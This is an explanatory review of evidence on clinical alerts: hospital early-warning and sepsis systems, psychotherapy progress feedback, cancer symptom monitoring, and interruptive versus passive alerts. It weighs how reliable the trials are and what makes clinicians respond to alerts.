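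Kidney alerts were already in routine use in Britain's National Health Service and many American health systems when Wilson's team ran its trial. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson credits Yale's commitment to rigorous research for revealing the possible harm, and says most other institutions "wouldn't systematically test these things." The trial's own safety checks would not have caught it early, because the outside board that reviewed the data four times during the trial looked at all six hospitals together, where death rates were the same with and without alerts.

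## Which hospital early warning systems changed what staff did?

Most of the hospital alert systems linked to fewer deaths send their alerts to someone whose job is to respond, such as a rapid response team. But nearly all of this evidence comes from non-randomised studies, and the randomised trials don't clearly fit this pattern. In one trial, sending alerts to a rapid response team made no detectable difference to deaths. In another, deaths fell by about a third when hospitals added a coloured icon to the patient list without requiring staff to respond to it.

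Unlike a therapist working alone, a hospital can choose who gets the warning, and it can attach a duty to respond.

### Alerts that changed little

In *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), Bailey and colleagues tested software that predicted which patients on eight general wards in St Louis would need intensive care. When a patient's risk crossed a threshold, the software sent a text page to the nurse in charge. The wards alternated between periods with and without the pages.

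The software predicted well which patients were at risk. Of the 2,353 patients it flagged, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the 17,678 others. But flagged patients were just as likely to die or go to intensive care whether or not the charge nurse got the page. A charge nurse can check on a patient but usually needs a doctor to change the treatment, so paging the nurse added a step between the alert and any change in treatment.

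Bedoya and colleagues reported a similar result in 2019 for a pop-up alert based on the National Early Warning Score. Nurses ignored most of the pop-ups, and deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change noticeably.

Many hospital alerts are for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early antibiotics can save lives. The University of Pennsylvania's health system used two sepsis alerts, one after the other. The first, which Guidi and colleagues studied in 2015, flagged patients whose vital signs and blood tests already pointed to sepsis. The second used machine learning to flag patients before they became severely ill. It raised few false alarms but missed most cases, with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 26%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

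Staff liked the newer alert less. Ginestra and colleagues (2019) surveyed the nurse and the doctor (or other prescriber) responsible for each patient within six hours of an alert, covering 362 alerts over six weeks.

| | Nurses | Doctors and other prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 180 | 107 |
| Found something new about the patient | 24% | 13% |
| Reported that the alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
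| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Half the nurses and 70% of the prescribers didn't reply, and their views may have differed. Still, the low ratings make sense. An alert early enough to be useful will often come while the patient looks well. A doctor who finds sepsis knows to give antibiotics and fluids, but there is no standard treatment for a stable patient who may become septic tonight. Giannini and colleagues compared patients before and after the newer alert was introduced and found that staff ordered more blood tests and fluids, but deaths did not fall.

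### Giving someone the job of responding

Kollef and colleagues (2014) used the St Louis software but changed who got the alert. They randomised 571 flagged patients. For half, the alert went to the rapid response team's nurse, who was expected to assess the patient, and for the rest nobody saw it. Death rates were similar (7.3% with the alert and 7.7% without), as were rates of transfer to intensive care (17.8% and 18.2%), but patients in the alert group left hospital about a day sooner.

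This trial was too small to settle much. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ranged from about half the comparison group's odds to about 75% above them.

Larger studies without randomisation have reported better results. Escobar and colleagues (2020) evaluated a programme at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, in which ward staff never saw the raw alerts. Nurses at a remote centre read the records of flagged patients and phoned the hospital's rapid response team when they thought someone should check on the patient. This spares ward staff many of the false alarms that lead them to distrust alerts.

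Verma and colleagues (2024) studied CHARTwatch, which sent alerts to doctors and nurses on the general medicine wards of a Toronto hospital, with a set pathway for responding. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested a system in a British district hospital that sent abnormal vital signs directly to the rapid response team. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, report on a similar system in Riyadh.

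The largest recent study of automatic notification, by Nahass and colleagues (2026), covered 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that updates every 15 minutes and is built into the records software many American hospitals buy from Epic. A score above 60 sent a notification to the rapid response team's phones (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). The software suppressed the notification if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

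Stanford Hospital used the same index with a threshold of 65, but its alert went to the patient's own nurse and doctor. They had to hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024).

| System | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Flagged patients at hospitals with the programme (15,487 stays) and without it (28,462) | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days |
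| CHARTwatch, Toronto | Before and after, with other wards as a check | Deaths, excluding palliative patients, fell from 2.1% to 1.6% |
| British district hospital | Before and after | Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%) |
| Riyadh | Before and after | Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient-days |
| RWJBarnabas, New Jersey | High-risk patients before and after | Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% |
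| Stanford | Patients just above and just below the threshold | Escalations in care were 10.4 percentage points lower |

Some of these studies recorded what staff did. In New Jersey, the rapid response team was activated in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Even with automatic notification, the team was not activated in most high-risk stays. In the British hospital, notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways.

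A more accurate algorithm doesn't necessarily produce better results. The Epic index was one of the least accurate of six scores in a direct comparison. At Stanford's threshold, about a fifth of its alerts were right, and it caught about a fifth of the deteriorations it was meant to predict. Complex models may not add much. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Danish study of more than 2 million hospital encounters, in which a machine-learning model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than the National Early Warning Score. Among patients who already had a high score, the gain was 78 per 10,000.

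### What else could explain the fall in deaths?

Before-and-after studies cannot separate the effect of an alert from the effects of other changes over the same period. In Toronto, deaths also fell on the comparison wards without CHARTwatch, from 2.1% to 1.9%. After adjustment, the risk of death fell by 26% on the wards with CHARTwatch and by 11% on the comparison wards. Dividing the relative risks (0.74 by 0.89) gives a reduction of about 17% that could be due to the alerts, but by a simple calculation the true effect could be anywhere from a halving of deaths to an increase of about 30%.

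The Kaiser study has a better comparison because hospitals adopted the programme at different times, so the researchers could compare flagged patients across hospitals. But Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that Kaiser also substantially expanded its rapid response staffing and reorganised how the teams worked. The extra staff might have saved lives even without the alerts.

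Studies that count deaths only among flagged patients can also show a falling death rate when no lives have been saved. If a hospital starts checking vital signs more often when it introduces an alert, the software gets more chances to flag people, including some with brief, harmless abnormalities. If it flagged about a quarter more patients and none of the extra ones died, the death rate among flagged patients would fall from 23.1% to 18.6%, the same fall as in New Jersey.

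Nahass and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk, which should deal with part of this. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and 18% after adjustment, so the later patients seem to have been somewhat less ill. The adjusted fall is still surprisingly large, at roughly 3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, with about 12 extra activations of the rapid response team. If the extra activations explained the whole benefit, the team would have saved a life on about one in four extra visits. More likely, the team also arrived sooner for patients it would have seen anyway, or something else improved. The researchers credit staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notification.

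The results of Stanford's study are harder to attribute to causes other than the alert. The study used regression discontinuity, which relies on patients who score 64.9 being almost identical to those who score 65.1, though only the second group triggers the alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert, and the researchers found no sudden difference in the patients' other measured characteristics.

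The weak point of the Stanford study is its outcome, "escalation", which meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Staff make the first two decisions themselves, and a nurse and doctor who have just met to discuss a patient may see less need to call the team. Fewer calls could mean that they solved the problem earlier, which would be a real benefit, or only that they didn't call. In New Jersey, the system was supposed to work partly through more calls to the rapid response team, while at Stanford fewer calls counted as success.

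### When staff answered, did patients do better?

The sepsis alert with the best record of response is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

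By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The article credits much of the difference to nurses and intensive care doctors helping to design TREWS, but adds that the two systems also differ in their training data, what they predict and the support hospitals gave them.

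After feedback from clinicians, the developers of TREWS set it to alert only once a patient shows a sign of organ trouble, the reverse of Pennsylvania's approach. Staff get less warning, but they are more likely to find something wrong when they reach the patient.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics, to see whether a quick response to the alert was linked to survival. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Henry and colleagues (2022) found that prompt confirmation was also associated with earlier antibiotics.

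Later summaries tend to present this association as cause and effect. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, for example, describes deaths as "reduced" when clinicians acted within three hours. But nobody randomised patients to a quick or slow response, so whatever led staff to respond quickly may also have affected the outcome.

Suppose that in a hypothetical hospital, responding to the alert has no effect on whether patients die. Of 1,000 flagged patients with sepsis, 600 have obvious signs, such as a fever and an infected wound, and 10% of them die. The other 400 are confused or weak for no clear reason, and 20% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts for obvious cases within three hours, but only 30% of alerts for unclear ones.

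| | Obvious cases | Unclear cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 | 120 | 48 + 24 = 72 | 12% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 120 | 280 | 12 + 56 = 68 | 17% |

In this hypothetical example, patients whose alerts staff confirmed promptly do better by 5 percentage points, even though the response did nothing to help them. That difference is larger than the one in the real study. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity, which removes some of this effect, but the things that make a doctor hesitate, such as a vague story or a patient who looks fine, are often missing from the record. Busy wards could have the same effect, since a nurse with too many patients will be slow to answer the alert and to do everything else.

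As in the therapy trials, the bias can also run the other way, if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients.

The Korean study *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed patients for whom DeepCARS, software that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs, had raised an alert. The researchers put patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours in the "AI-guided" group and everyone else in the "usual care" group. The AI-guided group had 35% lower mortality.

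This design also has a timing problem. Patients could enter the AI-guided group only if they lived long enough to be seen, so a patient who died two hours after the alert, before anyone came, could only be in the usual-care group. Statisticians call this immortal time bias, and it makes the treated group look better even if the treatment does nothing. The TREWS study has a milder version of this bias because its window was three hours instead of 24.

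### Displays that nobody had to answer

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024; final version 2025), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested a system based on nurses' behavior. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes than the rules require. CONCERN estimates the patient's risk from those patterns and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that the whole team sees on logging in. Hospital policy on when to call for help did not change, and they did not report how often anyone responded to the icon.

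The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 randomised wards and intensive care units across two American health systems. There were 181 deaths in the group with icons (0.55%) and 265 in the group without (0.95%), which NEJM Journal Watch calculates as one death prevented for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with icons. Patients with icons also had less sepsis and shorter stays. The paper gives the reduction in length of stay as 11.2%, but its ratio of 0.914 means 8.6%, which also matches the raw averages.

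Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely in the icon group, so staff evidently acted differently. Rossetti and colleagues think earlier transfers helped save lives.

A reduction of a third is large for an icon, and it could partly reflect how the trial counted deaths. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who was transferred to intensive care in an emergency and died there a week later would not be among the 181. Since the icons led to more transfers, this rule could exclude more deaths in the icon group.

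It can't explain the whole result, though. At the other group's rates, the icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 unplanned transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than that. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died, more than half the difference in deaths would remain.

More worryingly, the analysis excluded patients with orders not to resuscitate or to give only comfort care, if the order came before any of the events the trial counted. If a red icon prompted a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, that patient would be excluded, while a similar patient in the other group could still be counted. This is plausible because in the British study the number of patients with orders not to resuscitate rose from 99 to 135 after automatic notifications began. Counting every death on every randomised unit, regardless of orders, would show how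 much the exclusions affected the result.

A second randomised trial found that a passive display did not increase the hours patients spent free of serious events. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of patients' changing risk on an 85-bed heart ward, randomising 10,422 patient visits by cluster. The hospital trained its staff thoroughly but did not require any particular response to the display.

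Kim and colleagues suggest that weak predictions, the pandemic and the way the hospital introduced the display may have contributed. During development, the model's area under the curve was only 0.63 to 0.73. The trial also ran on a single ward, so the same staff probably cared for patients in both groups and may have become more watchful with all of them.

The two trials also measured different outcomes. Keim-Malpass and colleagues counted an emergency transfer to intensive care as a bad event, along with death and emergency intubation. If a display saves lives by prompting earlier transfers, this measure will hide much of the benefit. In CONCERN, for example, the raw death rate was 42% lower with the icons, but the combined rate of deaths and unplanned transfers was only about 10% lower (2.08% against 2.30%).

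Kim and colleagues introduced the DeepCARS early warning system at three Korean hospitals that couldn't afford a rapid response team. Alerts appeared beside the vital signs for nurses and doctors, who had been trained to interpret them but were not required to respond. They compared 93,828 admissions after the introduction with 70,933 before. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths by 15%.

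The software is unlikely to have caused the whole drop in deaths. On the adjusted figures, about 170 fewer patients died than expected, but the software flagged only 1,240 patients in the later period, so the alerts would have had to save about one flagged patient in seven to explain the drop. Staff did not start critical care or stronger antibiotics significantly sooner after an alert, and there were only about 30 fewer cardiac arrests than expected. The researchers did not record whether anyone responded to the alerts. Four of the researchers work for the company that makes the software, and a national disruption to Korean health care overlapped with most of the later period at one hospital.

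### What the randomised trials can and can't detect

Randomised trials of other kinds of alert have found fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software read patients' heart tracings and sent doctors a warning about those at high risk of dying. Among the trial's 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others.

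Arabi and colleagues (2025) switched on an electronic sepsis alert for wards at five Saudi hospitals in random order. Staff ordered more blood tests and fluids in the hours after an alert, and the adjusted risk of death across about 60,000 patients was 15% lower with the alert switched on. The trial lacks detailed data on how staff handled individual alerts.

In a smaller randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. Only three of the 11 studies in that review examined anything beyond the accuracy of the predictions.

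In trials that measure survival, the precision of the result depends mainly on how many patients died, so this table orders four of the randomised trials by number of deaths rather than number of patients.

| Trial | Who got the alert | Deaths in the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kollef and colleagues | Rapid response nurse, who was expected to assess the patient | About 43 | No difference |
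| Bailey and colleagues | Nurse in charge of the ward | 244 | No difference |
| Rossetti and colleagues | Whole team, as an icon with no required response | 446 | Risk 36% lower |
| Heart-tracing alert | Doctors, as a warning message | About 630 | Risk 17% lower |

The two trials with the most deaths found a benefit, and the two with the fewest did not. A trial needs about 1,200 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction, which is about what the Kaiser and Saudi studies reported. With 244 deaths, Bailey and colleagues could reliably detect only a reduction of about 30% or more. Their result is therefore some evidence that paging a charge nurse reduces deaths less than was reported for CONCERN, but a smaller reduction is still possible. With 43 deaths, Kollef and colleagues could not have reliably detected even a halving of deaths, so randomised trials have barely tested whether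 sending the alert to a rapid response team helps.

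## What gets clinicians to act on an alert?

Clinicians act on alerts far more often when answering them is somebody's job, or when the alert interrupts their work. The best evidence that patients also do better is for alerts sent to a dedicated responder. In trials with cancer patients, alerts to the usual oncology team had no effect, but alerts to nurse practitioners who phoned the patient reduced symptoms by about 40%. In psychotherapy, tools that help the therapist find out what has gone wrong seem to add a small benefit. Pop-up warnings change what clinicians click and sometimes what they prescribe, but few researchers have followed enough patients to see whether the warnings helped them.

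### Finding out what is wrong

The therapist in the invented clinic can see from the red signal that the man is doing badly, but not why. Lambert's group developed clinical support tools to fill that gap for patients whom the OQ-45 flags. In their usual form, the tools work like this:

1. The man fills in a second questionnaire of about 40 questions. It covers his working relationship with the therapist (the alliance), his motivation, the support he gets from other people and recent events in his life.
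2. The software compares his answers with those of other patients and marks the areas that look like problems.
3. The therapist works through the marked areas, starting with the alliance, and gets a list of suggestions for each. If he answers that they don't agree on what the therapy is for, she might ask him about it directly and settle on new goals.
4. If none of the areas explains the decline, she reconsiders the diagnosis or refers him for medication.

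Starting with the alliance makes sense, because therapists seem to neglect it, judging by the notes that Hatfield and colleagues read.

Three trials at the same university counselling centre tested the tools. In each, therapists got alerts for their flagged clients, and for some of those clients they also got the tools.

| Trial | Clients | Therapists | Flagged clients | Who decided which flagged clients got the tools |
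|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whipple and colleagues, 2003 | 1,339 | 49 | 278 | The therapists |
| Harmon and colleagues, 2007 | 1,374 | 72 | 369 | Random assignment |
| Slade and colleagues, 2008 | 1,101 | 73 | 328 | Random assignment |

Shimokawa and colleagues pooled these trials with three others from Lambert's group. The next table shows flagged patients' outcomes at the end of treatment, with each patient counted in the group they started in.

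| What the therapist got | Flagged patients | Reliably worse | Improved or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 318 | 20.1% | 22.3% |
| Alert | 427 | 13.6% | 30.9% |
| Alert, with the same feedback to the patient | 222 | 15.8% | 38.7% |
| Alert and clinical support tools | 415 | 11.3% | 37.6% |

No single trial had all four groups, so the rows mix patients from different years. Comparing patients within the same trial is fairer, and there the tools added 0.16 standard deviations to the effect of the alert, or 3.6 points on the OQ-45. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero (0.002) to 0.33 standard deviations. The difference in deterioration could easily be due to chance.

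Reviews often give much larger figures. Shimokawa and colleagues report an effect of 0.44 for alerts with tools, and Barkham and colleagues give a range of 0.36 to 0.53 for flagged patients. These figures compare alerts with tools to no feedback, so they include the benefit of the alert itself. The 0.44 also depends on control groups from other trials, because Harmon's and Slade's trials had no group without feedback.

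Whipple's trial is the weakest of the three because the therapists chose who got the tools. They may have chosen clients they expected to keep seeing, and clients who stay tend to do better anyway. The published result favoured the tools, but it reversed when Shimokawa and colleagues applied the same minimum-attendance rules to both groups. Without Whipple's trial, the tools' advantage among clients who stayed long enough to benefit was 0.29, or about 6 points. However, the tools may have influenced who stayed, which could bias that estimate.

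The tools probably help a little, but the evidence comes from students at one centre, in trials run by the system's developers. Detecting an effect of 0.16 reliably would take more than 1,200 flagged patients, and the pooled comparison had 661. In the later trials, therapists who got the tools a week or two after the alert did about as well as those who got them straight away, so a clinic doesn't have to provide them immediately.

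Making tools available is not enough to get clinicians to use them. In the youth clinics that Williams and colleagues studied, the software included a similar, optional questionnaire about obstacles to progress. The researchers left it out of their analysis partly because its use hardly varied. Clinicians there rarely opened the ordinary reports, so most probably never used the questionnaire.

### Someone whose job is to respond

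Kathi Mooney's group at the University of Utah built an automated phone line that chemotherapy patients call every day to rate their symptoms. *Automated home monitoring and management of patient‐reported symptoms during chemotherapy* (Mooney, Beck and colleagues, 2017) describes the group's first trial, in which the system sent alerts to the patients' own oncology teams. Of 1,028 alerts, 457 were for a symptom that the patient rated 8 or more out of 10. The teams contacted patients 20 times, and symptoms did not improve.

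In interviews, the clinicians said they had prescribed the best treatment at the start of chemotherapy and saw little to gain by changing it. They also lacked time, and nobody paid them for the follow-up. Yount and colleagues found a similar result in 2014 with 253 people who had advanced lung cancer. Patients reported symptoms by phone every week, and those whose serious symptoms were sent to their clinical team did no better than those whose reports were not passed on.

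For the second trial, Mooney's group hired nurse practitioners to answer the alerts. The trial randomised 358 patients, all of whom rated 11 symptoms every day. In one group, patients heard automated advice matched to their symptoms, and any of 29 response patterns, such as a rating of 5 or more, sent an alert to the nurse practitioners, who phoned the patient the same afternoon, seven days a week. The nurse practitioners could prescribe drugs, and software showed them what the national guidelines recommended. Nobody received the other group's ratings, but every call reminded those patients to contact their oncology team if they were worried. They did so on only 5% of the occasions when they rated a symptom 4 or more.

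Patients in the nurse practitioner group had total symptom scores about 43% lower (4.8 versus 8.4, on a scale that runs to 110) and 67% fewer days with a severe symptom. The nurse practitioners made 1,756 calls averaging 7 minutes, or a little over an hour of phone time per patient over about 11 weeks.

This trial changed several things at once, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. Mooney, Gullatte and colleagues (*Essential Components of an Electronic Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring and Management System*, 2024) randomised patients to five versions of the programme to separate the effects. The analysis covers the 757 patients who used it at least once.

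| What patients got | Average daily symptom score |
|---|---|
| Automated advice | 6.42 |
| Automated advice and an activity tracker | 6.94 |
| Calls from nurse practitioners using their own judgement | 5.13 |
| Calls from nurse practitioners using the guideline software | 5.22 |
| Automated advice, and calls with the guideline software | 4.56 |

The calls made the biggest difference. The guideline software added nothing to the nurse practitioners' own judgement, probably because they already knew the guidelines. Clinical support tools for therapists are different because the extra questionnaire gives the therapist new information from the patient.

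Neither trial shows that the alert was essential. A daily or weekly call from a nurse might make people feel better whatever prompted it, and no group got calls on a fixed schedule. Patients also knew that a high rating would bring a phone call, so some who didn't want one may have rated their symptoms lower. The cancer trials used those same ratings as their outcome, a weakness they share with most feedback trials in psychotherapy.

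Still, other cancer trials had similar results. *Effectiveness of Nurse-Led Digital Health Interventions on Symptom Management* (2026) reviews nine randomised trials. Most of the seven that measured symptoms or something closely related found a benefit. In the largest trial it describes, with 766 patients, quality of life improved for 34% of those who reported symptoms online and 18% of those in usual care, and worsened for 38% and 53%, respectively.

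Govindaraj, Agar and colleagues (2023) drew on 61 studies to explain why electronic systems for collecting patient-reported outcomes succeed or fail in routine cancer care (*Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes in Routine Cancer Clinical Care Using Electronic Administration*). They conclude that alerts fail when clinicians find them irrelevant or when they add to clinicians' work, and that patients' reporting and clinicians' responses may reinforce each other. If so, ignored alerts do harm beyond the patient concerned, because people who see no response to their answers have less reason to keep answering.

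### Supervisors and managers

In a therapy service, a therapist would naturally share an alert with their supervisor. In the English trial, therapists were told to take flagged cases to supervision first, but this was tested together with the alerts and training. A Scottish trial called MeMOS (Davidson, Rankin and colleagues, 2017) isolated the supervisor's part. All therapists received feedback on their patients' progress. In one condition, the software also alerted both therapist and supervisor when a patient failed to progress, so that they could discuss the case. Services switched to this condition in random order.

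MeMOS is the most direct test of sending the alert to a supervisor, and it doesn't support the idea. Patients did no better when the supervisor was involved. They also had fewer sessions, and their therapists rated them as more ill and less improved. The patients in that condition had more complex problems, which may have hidden some benefit. Supervisors are less able to respond than the nurse practitioners in the cancer trials, because they usually can't treat the patient themselves.

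Managers can influence whether therapists look at the alerts. As mentioned earlier, the leadership programme that Williams and colleagues tested in the 21 youth clinics affected how many reports clinicians opened. Over a year, clinic supervisors had 30 hours of training and a coaching call of about 20 minutes most weeks, and executives met the trainers monthly. The researchers also surveyed clinicians about how well their leaders supported the new system, and leaders used the answers to plan changes.

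The software's logs show how long the gain lasted. The table gives the number of additional young people per clinic per month, compared with clinics that had only training and technical help.

| Months since the start | More young people who filled in a questionnaire | More whose clinician opened a report |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 13 (programme ends) | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 35 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Nearly two years after the coaching stopped, about five-sixths of the gain in opened reports had disappeared. Williams and colleagues suggest that leaders may have needed continued coaching, although an earlier analysis found that their improved leadership lasted at least six months without it. Williams and colleagues also suggest that leaders may have dropped the system because they decided it didn't fit the way insurers and public programmes pay for care. The remedy depends on which explanation is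 right, since more coaching won't help if nobody pays for the time it takes to read a report.

The estimates are rough, since the analysis covers only 20 clinics after the researchers excluded one comparison clinic as an extreme outlier. If that clinic's staff used the system unusually often, excluding it made the programme look better than it was. But the trial is still the strongest evidence that managers affect clinicians' use of feedback. Young people at the clinics with the programme also improved somewhat more, by their caregivers' ratings.

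### Showing the patient the same feedback

A clinic can also show a red signal to the patient, in case the therapist ignores it. Hawkins and colleagues tried this in 2004 with 306 patients and five therapists at a hospital outpatient clinic. Patients did best when both they and their therapist got the feedback, and next best when only the therapist did. Harmon's and Slade's larger trials at the counselling centre didn't replicate this finding.

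Shimokawa and colleagues pooled the three trials and found that showing flagged patients their feedback improved outcomes by 0.16 standard deviations more than telling only the therapist. They concluded that this was not a significant benefit (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.36), but they judged clinical support tools effective on the same estimate of 0.16. The main difference is that the comparison for the tools had more patients, 661 against 410. The evidence therefore favours the tools over patient feedback much less than these conclusions suggest.

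Showing patients their scores may help some and discourage others. Flagged patients who got the feedback along with their therapist had 44% higher odds of improving and 35% higher odds of deteriorating than those whose therapist alone got it, though either difference could easily be chance. The possible increase in deterioration still deserves attention because people in crisis in Amsterdam recovered more slowly when they discussed their scores with their therapist.

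Both comparisons may understate the difference, since therapists who got the feedback alone were free to share it with their patients. In the English trial, which found some benefit for flagged patients, therapists routinely went through the graph with the patient. The best available evidence therefore makes it hard to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of the alert.

### Interrupting the clinician

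An interruptive alert stops the clinician until she answers it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared interruptive and passive alerts at three kinds of neurology clinic at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A model used each patient's records to estimate their risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly chose between the two alerts, using each half the time. The interruptive alert was a pop-up window, along with an icon in the patient summary. The passive alert was only the icon, which the clinician had to hover over to see the same message.

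| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

With the pop-up, clinicians were about eleven times as likely to decide to do an assessment. Walsh and colleagues report an 18-fold higher rate, but 18 is the odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when one of the rates is as high as 42%.

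In nearly half the cases where clinicians chose to assess the patient after a pop-up, they documented no assessment. Some may have assessed the patient without writing it down, and others may have clicked that answer just to close the window. Counting only documented assessments, the pop-up raised the rate from 8% in the same clinics a year earlier to 22%, or one extra assessment for every seven pop-ups.

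The icon alone did no better than no alert, and perhaps worse, given the earlier 8%. This may be because the same clinicians saw both versions and came to treat a patient without a pop-up as one they needn't worry about. If so, a clinic that used only icons might get a somewhat better response than 4%.

The trial can't show whether the alerts protected patients. Neither group had any recorded suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions within 30 days. The model's average risk estimate was a little over 3%, so if its estimates were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would be expected to attempt suicide. Either some attempts never reached the hospital's records, or the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics. If the model overestimated the risk, most of the extra assessments were of people at low risk. Each clinician also saw only about four pop-ups in six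 months, too few to show whether clinicians would respond less over time.

Interrupting clinicians doesn't always make them more likely to act on an alert. In a trial of warnings about combining the blood thinner warfarin with common painkillers, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) found that doctors heeded an alert requiring an answer no more often than the existing passive one, about a quarter of the time in each case.

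Their second trial, also from 2010, tested an alert that was close to a hard stop, meaning one that clinicians can't override. It blocked doctors from ordering warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the group without the block. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, which is a risk when clinicians can't override a mistaken alert.

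No trial covered here randomised therapists to a pop-up or a passive red signal. A clinic could easily build a pop-up, for instance by locking the session note until the therapist answers the signal. The neurology trial suggests that therapists would answer much more often, but also that the clinic should check whether they then act, because clicking takes less effort than having a conversation.

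### Fewer alerts, ranked by importance

Tiering means showing alerts differently according to how serious they are, so that clinicians can tell which ones deserve an interruption. The usual evidence for it is Paterno and colleagues' (2009) comparison of two American hospitals. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately serious drug-interaction alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without. For the most serious alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the tiered system didn't let doctors override those. The study covered only two hospitals and wasn't randomised, so other differences between them could explain the gap for moderately serious alerts.

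Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of removing drug-interaction alerts in nine Dutch intensive care units, where constant monitoring makes many interactions less dangerous than on an ordinary ward. In random order, the units switched off the alerts that experts considered irrelevant there. Afterwards, patients got 12% fewer of the high-risk drug combinations that the remaining alerts covered.

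This result is better evidence than a fall in the override rate, because doctors must have changed what they prescribed. The trial is also one of the few in which removing warnings made care safer by some measure, though not every risky combination harms a patient.

Therapy systems already have two tiers, yellow and red, and therapists get too few signals for removing some to save much time.

Another popular suggestion is to explain each alert, so that clinicians can see its reasons and trust it more. But explanations may also make them trust it more when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases with help from an AI model. When the model was deliberately biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on didn't significantly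 reduce this drop. The study used written cases rather than live alerts, but it gives no reason to expect that explanations will help clinicians reject wrong alerts.

### When a response helps the patient

For some alerts, the main difficulty is getting the clinician to respond, because the treatment is known to work. In heart failure, for example, four classes of drug prolong life in patients whose hearts pump weakly, but many of these patients don't get all four.

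*Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* (2026) reviews six studies of software meant to help doctors start recommended drugs and raise their doses. One of them, BETTER CARE-HF, randomised care for 2,211 outpatients to an alert during the visit, a separate message listing the doctor's eligible patients, or neither. Doctors started the missing drug for 29.6% of patients with the alert, 15.6% with the message and 11.7% with neither. The alert and the message gave much the same information, but only the alert reached the doctor while the patient was there. A red signal four minutes before a session is better timed than a monthly list for the same reason.

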